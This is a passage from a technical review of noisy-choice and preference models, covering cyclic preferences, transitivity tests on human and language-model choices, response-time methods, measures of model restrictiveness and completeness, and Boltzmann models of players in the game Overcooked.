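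We can write the example as values plus noise. If each annotator's favourite response has a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1, then all three responses have an average utility of 2 and their noise terms have the same distribution. But the noise terms aren't independent, and the way they vary together creates the cycle.

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of models with i.i.d. noise, which is all they mean by the term, but random utility models in the usual sense can violate it. Choices can also satisfy weak transitivity even though no random utility model can produce them. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, someone always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C half the time.

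The Bradley–Terry model, when fitted to the three groups, gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% split in every pair. Raheja and Pochhi list cycles and annotator differences as separate ways that preference data violate the model, but in this example the annotator differences cause the cycle.

Differences between annotators are likely in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, notes that the standard model assumes one preference mechanism for all annotators, although they may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Pairwise frequencies often can't reveal these differences. If every pair splits 50–50, half the annotators may rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or all of them may be guessing. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of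 annotator requires rankings of three or more responses.

Knowing who made each judgement helps. In the three-group example, if a different random annotator judges each pair, a third of triples are cycles, which is more than the Bradley–Terry model allows. There are no cycles if one annotator judges all three pairs.

### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

The best-known evidence for cycles comes from Tversky's lottery experiment, published in 1969. When two lotteries had similar prizes, their chances of winning looked almost the same, so people tended to choose the one with the larger prize. When the prizes were far apart, the difference in chances was obvious, and people tended to choose the lottery with the better chance. Some people's choices therefore formed a cycle.

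In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. A violation of weak transitivity isn't enough to show that a person's preferences are intransitive, because one person can behave like the three groups of annotators. Someone who follows each of the three rankings on a third of the days in a year will show a majority cycle over the year without ever having a cyclic preference. To rule this out, the choices must also violate the triangle inequality or another condition of random utility.

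A later experiment tried to produce cycles in another way. In *Risky decision making*, the researchers started from a known mistake. Many undergraduates prefer lottery C to lottery A below, although A is better:

| Lottery | Prizes and chances |
|---|---|
| A | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| B | $96 (90%), $12 (10%) |
| C | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

Option B lies between options A and C, and it is easier to see that A beats B and that B beats C than to see that A beats C. Someone who gets the two easier comparisons right but still prefers C to A has a cyclic preference. The researchers used a model that separates true preferences from random errors and found that very few participants, if any, had a truly cyclic preference.

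The participants also chose dominated lotteries less often as the experiment went on, and their repeated answers weren't independent. Many tests of transitivity treat repeated answers as independent draws with fixed probabilities, so they may misjudge how much of the variation is due to chance.

Most tests assume that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. A small dataset will usually pass, which tells us little. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails somewhere and tests whether the data can rule that out.

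For each triple, Toyoda's test measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest cycle. The test statistic is the smallest such distance over all triples, and it must exceed 4.23 to establish transitivity at the 5% level. Suppose people compare each of three pairs 100 times, and choose A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each. The nearest cycle differs from these frequencies only in the last pair, and the statistic is 4.03, which is too low. With 110 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, it is 4.43, which is enough.

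In Toyoda's simulations with 3 to 15 items, the test wrongly classified the choices as transitive about 5% of the time in the hardest case. But passing the test establishes only weak transitivity. In the example with three shares of 60%, people would choose A over C 69% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Models that allow cycles

We can fit a model that allows cycles and see whether it does better than one that doesn't, instead of testing for cycles directly. Okahara and colleagues split the log-odds into score differences, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and a cyclic part.

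Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 70% of the time each. The log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.85, 0.85 and −0.85. These add up to 0.85, whereas score differences would add up to zero. Dividing the 0.85 evenly gives each comparison a cyclic part of 0.28, and subtracting it leaves 0.56, 0.56 and −1.13, which are exact score differences. In the three-group example, the scores are equal and the whole pattern is cyclic. The cyclic part has as many free parameters as the Bradley–Terry model has restrictions, so Okahara and colleagues use a prior that keeps it close to zero unless the data support a larger value.

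Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, tested a different model of this kind on matches that they had held back from the fitting. Their model gives each pair of players its own log-odds, but limits how complex the whole table of log-odds can be:

| | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Accuracy when cycles are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Professional tennis | 65.8% | 65.2% |

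StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players choose from many combat units with different strengths, so a strategy that beats one opponent may lose to another. Tennis players have fewer such options, and allowing cycles made predictions of tennis matches slightly worse. The comparison is informative because a model that allows cycles doesn't automatically predict new data better.

In the fitted StarCraft model, 70% of triples violate a condition close to strong transitivity. But only 1.9% of all pairs of players had met in the training data, so most of the probabilities used to calculate the 70% are predictions for pairs with no recorded games. The data are also game results, and human preferences may be more or less cyclic than these.

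### Language models' own choices

Several recent tests study choices made by language models. A researcher can easily ask a model the same question many times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare every pair of items in sets of 50. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity and compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single noisy ranking.

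The shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain in nearly all cases, and it remained when the wording and order were held fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The excess varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess as small as 0.02 points may not mean much, because the simulations approximate the gap between two items from how often each wins overall.

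Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models plus some random guessing. In most cases, it predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The mixture is a random utility model, so its success counts against a single ranking with i.i.d. noise but not against random utility.

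The rankings in a mixture needn't represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the largest one, which looks like confusion about one fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of several rankings from a single ranking with correlated noise.

They fitted the same mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, represented a preference for protecting law-abiding and high-status people, and a third had the remaining 15%. The second component roughly reverses the first, which an average over the respondents would hide.

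Wasson and colleagues tested the triangle inequality and the other conditions for random utility directly. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles such as loyalty, fairness and physical care. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gives 60 sets of choices across the five models. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the choice probabilities from each model's distribution over its first word, so there was no sampling error.

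| Condition | Sets that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | 13 of 60 |

Random utility did worse than weak transitivity partly because its requirements are strict when a model makes the same choice almost every time. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, random utility requires it to choose A over C at least 98% of the time.

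Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severity levels and orders, the averages for four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and random utility. Gemini's averages fit a random utility model, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

Averaging answers across prompts or people can hide cycles as well as create them. Suppose one wording always leads people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and another always leads to the reverse choices. If the two wordings are weighted equally, every average is 50%, and the combined data satisfy even the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers should therefore test transitivity before they combine answers from different prompts or people.

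An earlier paper, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), tested ten Llama models and found more support for mixtures of transitive preferences, which were the preferred explanation in most cases. Only the chat and instruction-tuned versions showed intransitivity. Developers often use preference data to train such versions, but the test doesn't show that this training caused the intransitivity.

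No one seems to have published a comparable test on human ratings of language-model responses. It would require at least three responses per prompt, with every pair judged many times. Rankings couldn't replace these pairwise judgements, because a ranking can't contain a cycle even if the annotator's separate judgements would.

### What response times add

All these tests use only what people choose. Without assumptions about the noise, we can't infer from choice frequencies which option is worth more. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gets around this by also using how long each choice takes. It relies on a well-established finding from psychology that people decide faster when the difference between two options seems larger.

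In the earlier example of lopsided noise, the person took ticket B 90% of the time although it was worth $1 less than A. When they take B, it seems better by only 25 or 75 cents, so they decide slowly. When they take A, it seems better by more than $14, so they decide quickly. An observer can therefore detect the lopsided noise from response times, but not from choice frequencies alone.

Let D be how much better x seems than y on a given occasion. If the noise averages zero, the average of D is the true value gap, which we can write as

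v(x) − v(y) = ∫ [P(D > g) − P(D < −g)] dg

where g runs over all positive sizes of gap. Each size of gap corresponds to a response time, with larger gaps giving shorter times. P(D > g) is therefore the probability that the person chooses x within some time limit, and P(D < −g) is the probability that they choose y within the same limit. If the first is at least as large as the second for every time limit, the integral can't be negative, so x is worth at least as much as y.

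Suppose a person chooses x in 70% of trials. If they choose x within one second in 15% of trials and y within one second in 5%, and x stays ahead at every longer time limit, we can infer that they value x at least as highly as y. If they choose y within one second more often than x, the test is inconclusive, however often they choose x overall. The test is also inconclusive for the tickets, because A leads among the fast choices and B leads overall, but an analyst who used it would avoid wrongly concluding that B is better.

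The method needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, and we don't have to know exactly how speed depends on the perceived gap. But speed must depend on the gap in the same way for both options. If people click the top response on impulse, those choices will be quick for a reason unrelated to value.

Response times can also help determine whether a cycle is real. If they confirm a strict preference at all three steps of a cycle, no set of values can explain the choices, whatever the noise. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) developed a method of this kind, applied it to two datasets, and found that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflected truly cyclic preferences. This conflicts with the view that nearly all cycles are due to noise or changing rankings, though the conclusion depends on the assumed link between response time and preference.

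With a stronger assumption, response times yield exact predictions. Suppose the noise in the difference between two options is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair, and that people choose x over z 80% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. To predict the choice between x and y, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find the time by which people have made 1/(2 × 0.6), or 83%, of their choices of y over z. A decision takes exactly this long when the perceived gap equals the true gap between y and z.
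2. Find what share of the choices of x over z people have made by that time.
3. Multiply this share by 80%.

If the share in the second step is 91%, people should choose x over y 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model also predicts. If it is 85%, they should choose x 68% of the time. Comparing the prediction with actual choices between x and y tests the assumption of common noise without requiring the noise to be Gumbel. *Time will tell* (2021), the published version of the paper, calls such predictions remarkably accurate.

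Response times could also help when annotators have different preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover a group's average preference from anonymous comparisons with response times. It uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, although recording them would take little effort. Researchers would also have to separate the time annotators spend reading long responses from the time they spend on difficult choices.

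## Predicting new choices and measuring what a model rules out

Predicting new choices can test a model that fits every recorded choice, but only if the researcher holds something fixed between the old choices and the new ones. Suppose people choose the better of two options 60% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other. Logit fits this with a β of 0.41. If β stays the same, a gap of 3 triples the log-odds, so the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and people should choose the better option 77% of the time.

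If they actually choose the better option 65% of the time, logit with a fixed β is wrong. The result is still consistent with monotonicity, because people favour the better option, and with invariance, because the share rose with the gap. Refitting β to 0.21 would match the second gap exactly, but that gap would then no longer test the model.

Weaker assumptions give vaguer predictions. If the noise distribution is fixed but its shape is unknown, the model predicts only that the share will be at least 60%. With a fixed β it predicts 77%, but experiments have often found that β changes between treatments. Researchers who infer the reward from behaviour have to hold the reward fixed as well.

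Any error in the estimate of β also affects the prediction. With 100 choices at each gap, the difference between 77% and 65% is less than one standard error, because tripling the log-odds also triples their standard error. With 1,000 choices at each gap, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors.

### Three kinds of held-out data

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the usual way to measure how well a model predicts new data. The researcher splits the data into a training set and a test set, estimates the model's parameters on the training set and measures its prediction errors on the test set. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into several parts, uses each part once as the test set and averages the errors.

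How much this tests depends on what goes into the test set:

| Held-out data | Example | Prediction of a saturated model | Prediction of logit with one β |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices in the same problem | More choices at a gap of 1 | 60% | 60% |
| A new problem | Choices at a gap of 3 | None | 77% |
| A new domain | Different people choosing between insurance plans | None | Depends on whether β carries over |

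A saturated model predicts new choices in the same problem very well. Like a lookup table, it stores the choice frequencies observed in each problem and predicts them again. With enough data, no other model that uses the same information can predict better. Its success shows that behaviour is stable but doesn't explain why people choose as they do.

A researcher can easily run this weak test by accident. If several annotators rate each pair of responses and the researcher splits the ratings at random, most pairs in the test set will also be in the training set. To test the model on new problems, the researcher has to hold out whole pairs or, better, whole prompts.

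### Transfer between domains

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a method for the third kind of test. They estimate a model on data from some domains and call its average error in a new domain the transfer error. Because some domains are harder to predict than others, they also define two ratios:

- The **normalised transfer error** divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted directly to the new domain.
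- The **transfer deterioration** divides it by the error of the same model when fitted directly to the new domain.

Andrews and colleagues forecast these measures for an unobserved domain by repeatedly training on some of the available domains, testing on the others and pooling the results. The resulting intervals are valid if the domains are like random draws from a common population. They also give a version for new domains from a different population.

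They applied the method to certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people value as much as a lottery. Each domain was a different group of participants. The models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, in which people also misweigh probabilities. They compared these models with two flexible machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

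Within most groups, the machine-learning methods predicted slightly better. Across groups, excluding the top and bottom 5% of results, the normalised transfer error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. When Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well, so the random forest had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people.

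This study concerns how people value lotteries, so it isn't direct evidence about noisy choice. The ratios would also need careful interpretation if applied to noisy choices. In the example with a gap of 3, each choice counts as 1 if the person takes the better option and 0 otherwise. Predicting 77% gives an average squared error of 0.242, and the best possible prediction, 65%, gives 0.2275. The ratio is only 1.06, because most of the error comes from randomness that no model could predict. Even a prediction of 50% would give a ratio of only 1.10.

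### Completeness

A measure called completeness removes the unpredictable part. Liang gives the formula, which comes from a 2022 paper by Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

A model's completeness is 0 if it predicts only as well as a naive baseline, such as assuming that people choose at random, and 1 if it predicts as well as the available information allows. If there are many observations of each problem, a lookup table can estimate the lowest achievable error.

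For the gap of 3, the three errors are 0.25 for the baseline, 0.242 for logit with a β of 0.41, and 0.2275 for the best prediction. Logit's prediction of 77% therefore achieves about a third of the possible reduction in error from the baseline.

Suppose the researcher instead fits one β to both gaps. The best value is 0.23, which predicts shares of 56% and 67%, close to the actual 60% and 65%. Completeness is now 94%. The model scores well because it is evaluated on the same choices used to fit it. A saturated model would get 100% on the same data, so high completeness is informative only if we know how well the model would have fitted other data.

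### Selten's measure and its defect

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure that accounts for how much a model rules out. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, write it as the model's pass rate on real data minus its area, which is the share of all possible data sets that the model fits exactly. A model that allows everything has a pass rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero.

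The measure suits theories that allow a region of outcomes. Regular QRE passed the statistical test in 14 of Friedman and Mauersberger's 16 matching pennies games, a pass rate of 0.875. Subtracting its average area of 0.183 gives a score of 0.69. Symmetric QRE scores 0.55.

Logit QRE passed in five games and allowed only a curve, which has no area, so it scores 0.31. But a curve would still have no area if it wound back and forth until it came very close to every point in the square. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that Selten's measure rates models with zero area as maximally restrictive, however much behaviour they can approximate. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, notes that the measure also treats all misses as equally bad, which makes it hard to apply to models that predict probabilities.

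### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), the published version of the 2020 paper, measure how close a model can get to simulated data instead of whether it fits exactly. The researcher first chooses an eligible set, which contains all the behaviour that counts as conceivable, and draws many data sets from it at random. Restrictiveness is then

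r = (average distance from the simulated data to the model's closest prediction) / (average distance from the simulated data to the baseline)

A model with r = 0 can match everything in the eligible set. If r = 1, the model fits simulated data no better than the baseline. The 2020 version describes the measure as a quantitative extension of falsifiability, because it gives a number instead of a yes-or-no answer to whether any observation could refute a theory.

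To compute it for logit with known payoffs, consider the two gaps of 1 and 3 again. A data set is a pair of shares. Let the eligible set contain every pair in which people choose the better option at least half the time, and let the baseline predict 50% for both gaps. Here are three simulated pairs:

| Simulated shares (gap of 1, gap of 3) | Closest logit prediction | Squared distance to logit | Squared distance to baseline |
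|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 90% | 64%, 85% | 0.011 | 0.163 |
| 75%, 95% | 74%, 96% | 0.0002 | 0.265 |
| 90%, 60% | 58%, 73% | 0.118 | 0.170 |

Over the whole eligible set, the average squared distance is about 0.032 for logit and 0.167 for the baseline, so restrictiveness, the ratio of the two, is about 0.19. This means that logit removes 81% of the baseline's error on random data.

The third pair fits badly because the share falls as the gap grows, which invariance already rules out. If we keep only pairs in which the share rises, restrictiveness drops to about 0.03, so with these two gaps the logit formula excludes very little beyond what any fixed noise distribution already excludes. Logit removes about 97% of the baseline's error on random rising pairs but only 94% on the actual pair of 60% and 65%, so its completeness of 94% is no evidence for logit here.

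The model has zero restrictiveness in a single decision when the noise is unrestricted. Haile and colleagues proved that for any set of positive choice frequencies, some noise distribution produces exactly those frequencies, so the distance from every simulated data set to the model's closest prediction is zero. The distance is still zero when a frequency is exactly zero, because the model's predictions can get arbitrarily close to it.

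### Logit in 466 games

Fudenberg and colleagues computed both measures for models of how people play games they have not seen before. The data covered 466 games in which each player has three actions. They compared three models:

- **Logit level-1** assumes that people expect the opponent to choose at random and respond according to the Boltzmann formula. It has one parameter, β, which is the same in every game.
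- **The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model** assumes several levels of sophistication. People at the lowest level choose at random, and everyone else responds perfectly to a mixture of the levels below. Its one parameter sets how common each level is.
- **Logit cognitive hierarchy** uses the same levels but adds Boltzmann noise to the responses, so it has two parameters.

The baseline predicted that people choose each action a third of the time. The eligible set imposed only weak limits. People could choose an action at most a third of the time if it was always worse than some other action, and had to choose it at least a third of the time if it was always better than the others.

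| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit level-1 | 0.727 | 0.970 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 0.436 | 0.992 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 0.729 | 0.971 |

With a single β for all the games, logit level-1 captured nearly three-quarters of the predictable variation in real play, but it was only 3% better than guessing on simulated play. Since the model fits simulated play so poorly, it could easily have failed on real play, and its success there is evidence that people respond noisily to payoffs. Adding levels of sophistication barely improved the fit.

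The result supports noisy choice more than it supports QRE, because at level 1 people ignore the opponent's incentives. The 0.970 also combines what monotonicity excludes with what the logit formula excludes, because the eligible set includes many data sets in which people choose worse actions more often than better ones. Simulating only frequencies that follow the order of the payoffs would separate the two.

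The test data were held-out choices in the same games. This would be the weakest of the three tests for a saturated model, but a model with one β for all 466 games can't store a separate frequency for each.

### Logit against AI procedures

A researcher can't list everything that a language model or neural network might predict. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, therefore apply restrictiveness to whole procedures. They give a procedure noise-free simulated data, let it produce a prediction rule and measure that rule's errors on new data. A high restrictiveness score can mean either that the procedure rules out a lot or that it learns poorly.

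One of their applications is consumer choice, which economists often study with noisy-rational models. Each simulated market had 24 breakfast cereals that differed in price, sugar content and whether they go mushy in milk. Simulated consumers had varied tastes, disliked high prices and chose with Gumbel noise. Each procedure used the market shares in 100 markets to predict the shares in 100 new ones.

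The study compared three logit models with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, and with the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5. Ordinary logit gives all consumers the same tastes, nested logit lets cereals of the same type be closer substitutes, and mixed logit lets tastes vary across consumers. In one version, Claude worked as an agent that could run code on the data. In the other, it had to write the prediction program without running anything.

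Fudenberg and colleagues also checked the price effects that each fitted rule implied. An own-price effect is the percentage change in a product's share when its price rises by 1%, and a cross-price effect is the change when another product's price rises. The last column shows completeness on real cereal data, with TabPFN as the standard for the best achievable error:

| Procedure | Restrictiveness, shares | Restrictiveness, own-price effects | Restrictiveness, cross-price effects | Completeness |
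|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.267 | 0.165 |
| Nested logit | 0.173 | 0.409 | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| Mixed logit | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.416 | 0.167 |
| TabPFN | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.172 | 1 |
| Claude agent | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.106 | 1.149 |
| Claude without running code | 0.871 | 0.653 | 0.884 | −0.802 |

Nested and mixed logit fitted the simulated shares better than ordinary logit, but their estimates of cross-price effects were less accurate. Both models relax Luce's axiom, which should have helped them describe how people switch between products. A better fit to choices therefore didn't guarantee better predictions of how choices respond to price changes. The models were fitted to market shares, and other ways of estimating them might do better.

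The AI procedures other than the last were much less restrictive and predicted the real shares much better. But the comparison on real data gave them an advantage. The same 24 products appeared in every real market, so TabPFN and Claude could learn how popular each product was, while the logit models in the study used only its price, sugar content and mushiness. Claude's training data may also have included the public data.

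The AI procedures' lower scores also don't count against noisy rationality. Every simulated consumer was a noisy-rational chooser, so restrictiveness here measures how much of that family of models each procedure leaves out, not how much the family itself excludes.

The paper's other application, to certainty equivalents, only illustrates the method. Claude reached a completeness of about 0.99 on real lottery valuations both with and without running code. But with 100 training lotteries, its restrictiveness was 0.025 with code and 0.328 without, which means the version with code could have fitted a far wider range of data.

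### Fixing the parameters beforehand

Researchers normally calculate completeness using the parameter values that best fit the current data. Einsiedler proposes using earlier research to set a probability distribution over the values in advance, then scoring the theory by the average error of values drawn from that distribution, without fitting anything to the new data.

For example, suppose earlier experiments make β values of 0.2 and 0.6 equally plausible, and in new data people choose the better option 65% of the time at a gap of 3. A β of 0.2 predicts 65% and scores almost 1. A β of 0.6 predicts 86% and scores −0.93, far worse than guessing. The average score is 0.04. A researcher who could adjust β to the new data would score 1, but nearly all of that score would come from the adjustment.

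Einsiedler tested theories of risk on certainty equivalents that 179 people reported for 25 lotteries. With parameter values drawn from a distribution based on the literature, expected utility retained 85% of the completeness it achieved when fitted, prospect theory 66% and disappointment aversion 3%. In disappointment aversion, people dislike outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. Almost all of that theory's success depended on fitting its parameters to the data.

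Einsiedler's version of restrictiveness also counts the behaviour that the parameter distribution rules out. The formulas of these theories ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but the distributions based on the literature ruled out most of what the formulas allowed. This work does not concern noisy choice, but the same method would suit the Boltzmann model. Researchers could publish a distribution for β before an experiment and then score its predictions without refitting.

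### Combining fit and flexibility

Completeness and restrictiveness rank two models only if one of them scores at least as well on both. Often the model that fits better is also the more flexible one, and Cueva criticises the measures for leaving such cases undecided. The alternative is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data, including a penalty for flexibility:

description length = −log(probability of the data at the best-fitting parameters) + complexity

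To calculate a model's complexity, we find the highest probability it can give each possible data set, add up these probabilities and take the natural logarithm. Suppose a person chooses twice between a better and a worse option, so there are four possible sequences. For a saturated model, the highest probabilities are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so its complexity is 0.92. Logit with a nonnegative β can't give the worse option a probability above 0.5, so the highest probability of choosing it twice is 0.25. This lowers the sum to 1.75 and the complexity to 0.56. Random choice has no parameters and a complexity of zero.

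| Choices | Random choice | Logit | Saturated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option twice | 1.39 | **0.56** | 0.92 |
| One of each | **1.39** | 1.95 | 2.30 |
| Worse option twice | 1.39 | 1.95 | **0.92** |

The saturated model always fits the observed choices at least as well as the other models, but it predicts new choices better only when the person chooses in a way that logit rules out.

Cueva used this measure to compare models of social preferences in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Some versions of the models only listed which choices each theory allows, and others added random utility. Only the versions with random utility described the data more briefly than a code that uses no theory.

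Cueva's simulations also show that cross-validation can favour a false model. Cueva generated certainty equivalents from expected utility and used each method to choose between that theory and a more flexible rival with the same number of parameters. The choice was correct in 68% of cases with cross-validation and 99% with description length. The parameters of expected utility were hard to estimate separately in this design, so its predictions for held-out lotteries were unstable.

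### What counts as conceivable

There is no single correct eligible set, and a model's restrictiveness depends on which one is used. Consider logit with a nonnegative β in a single decision between two options. If the share choosing the higher-utility option could conceivably be anything from 0% to 100%, the model's restrictiveness is 0.5, because it matches shares above 50% perfectly and does no better than a 50% guess on shares below 50%. If only shares above 50% are conceivable, its restrictiveness is zero.

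Some changes to the eligible set have little effect on restrictiveness. Fudenberg and colleagues tightened the limits on the frequencies of very good and very bad actions in the 466 games, and the restrictiveness of logit level-1 never fell below 0.89. They also proved that small changes in how often each data set is drawn have only a small effect on the slightly different measure in the 2020 version.

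The choice of problems can matter more. Prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, 0.57 on a set with three and 0.83 on a set with six. A score therefore describes a model together with a set of problems, and an experimenter can often make a test more demanding by choosing different problems.

Both measures also depend on how we score errors. At a gap of 3, the prediction of 77% captures about a third of the predictable variation with squared error, but only 17% if we score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The cereal study shows that how we score errors can even change which model looks more flexible, since mixed logit came closer than ordinary logit to the simulated shares but not to the simulated price effects.

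## Tests with a known reward, and the cost of a false model

Researchers who infer rewards can still test the Boltzmann model directly by giving people a task whose reward is known. They can't then adjust the reward to fit what people do, so the model's predictions can turn out to be wrong.

### Predicting players in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, ran such a test on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens. At each moment, a model predicted which of six actions a player would take next. Its score was the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the player's actual action. Lower scores are better, and giving all six actions equal probability scores log(6), or 1.79.

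They compared four models:

- an optimal policy, which a reinforcement learning program found by playing with copies of itself
- the Boltzmann model, calculated from the game's reward
- behaviour cloning, a neural network trained to imitate recordings of other people in the same kitchen
- their own model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, which uses the game's reward but needs no human recordings in advance

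The optimal policy and the Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing in any kitchen. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning.

The Boltzmann model scored poorly partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. The game records an action about every 0.15 seconds, so slow reactions alone could explain many of the stay actions. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed them, the Boltzmann model's score improved, but the other two models still scored better.

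They also set β to 10 rather than fitting it to the recordings, because at lower values the simulated players delivered almost no soup. Random guessing is the Boltzmann model with β at zero, so the best-fitting β would have scored at least as well as guessing on the same recordings. The result therefore counts against a β high enough for the simulated players to deliver soup, and a much lower β would wrongly predict that people rarely deliver it.

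More recent work relies on human data as well as rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to help people build houses in a game based on Minecraft. Only the human player knows which house to build, so the assistant has to work it out. Training the assistants required a model of the human player, and the best models combined planning towards the known goal with imitation of recorded players.

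### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan trace the Boltzmann model's failure to its assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose a person can walk to work by route A or route B, and B is better. If β times the difference in value is 2, the model predicts that the person takes A on 12% of days. Even if the person has taken A every day so far, the model still predicts a 12% chance of A tomorrow, because the reward is already known and the model treats each day's choice as independent. But people have habits, so someone who takes A four days in a row will probably take it on the fifth.

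The Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential formula to whole policies:

p(π) is proportional to exp(β·J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Each person has one policy and keeps it, and policies with higher rewards are more common. As we watch a person act, we can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the policies they might have. The model also needs a starting distribution that weights policies before the reward comes in. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours consistent people, who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. With their setting, the predictions for the two routes are:

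| Days observed so far, all on route A | Boltzmann model: chance of A tomorrow | Policy distribution: chance of A tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 71% |
| 4 | 12% | 93% |

The new model is flexible enough to give every mixture of A and B some probability, so no long-run frequency from one person can refute it. With enough data, its predictions approach the person's own past frequencies, as the predictions of a lookup table would.

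The model does assume that a person's policy never changes, so in a repeated choice like this one, the order of the choices doesn't affect how likely the sequence is. A month of A followed by a month of B is exactly as likely as two months of alternating between them. A clear trend in many people's choices, such as one caused by learning, would therefore contradict the model.

It also predicts how common each habit is. In the example, about 17% of people should take the worse route more than half the time, whereas the Boltzmann model predicts that nobody will in the long run. Each of these people violates monotonicity, even though the population favours the better route. With a known reward, a researcher could check the 17% figure by observing many people for long enough.

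Laidlaw and Dragan tested whether the reward contributes to the predictions. They replaced their model with a distribution over random policies that ignored the reward but could still learn from each player's actions. It did about as well as the full model when the data included stay actions, largely by predicting "stay", but did poorly once they removed those actions.

### When people want something else

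All these tests assume that people want what the task rewards. A player in Overcooked may also want to avoid effort, try out the controls or please their partner. If so, standing still for a moment may not be a mistake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people for their reward functions doesn't solve this, because the researcher would have to trust the same people's reports, so they used simulated people.

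A failed prediction therefore shows that the model or the assigned reward is wrong, but not which. In the matching pennies game, for example, QRE fit the players' choices once researchers included risk aversion in the reward. Researchers can also include a penalty for effort, but if they add a separate bonus for each action and can set it to any value, the model can again fit any behaviour. It is safer to estimate a single effort penalty in some kitchens and use it to predict behaviour in others.

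### Which errors change the inferred reward

Some errors in the Boltzmann model don't prevent it from recovering the correct reward from behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan's conclusion that the model can't recover the correct reward if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is therefore too strong.

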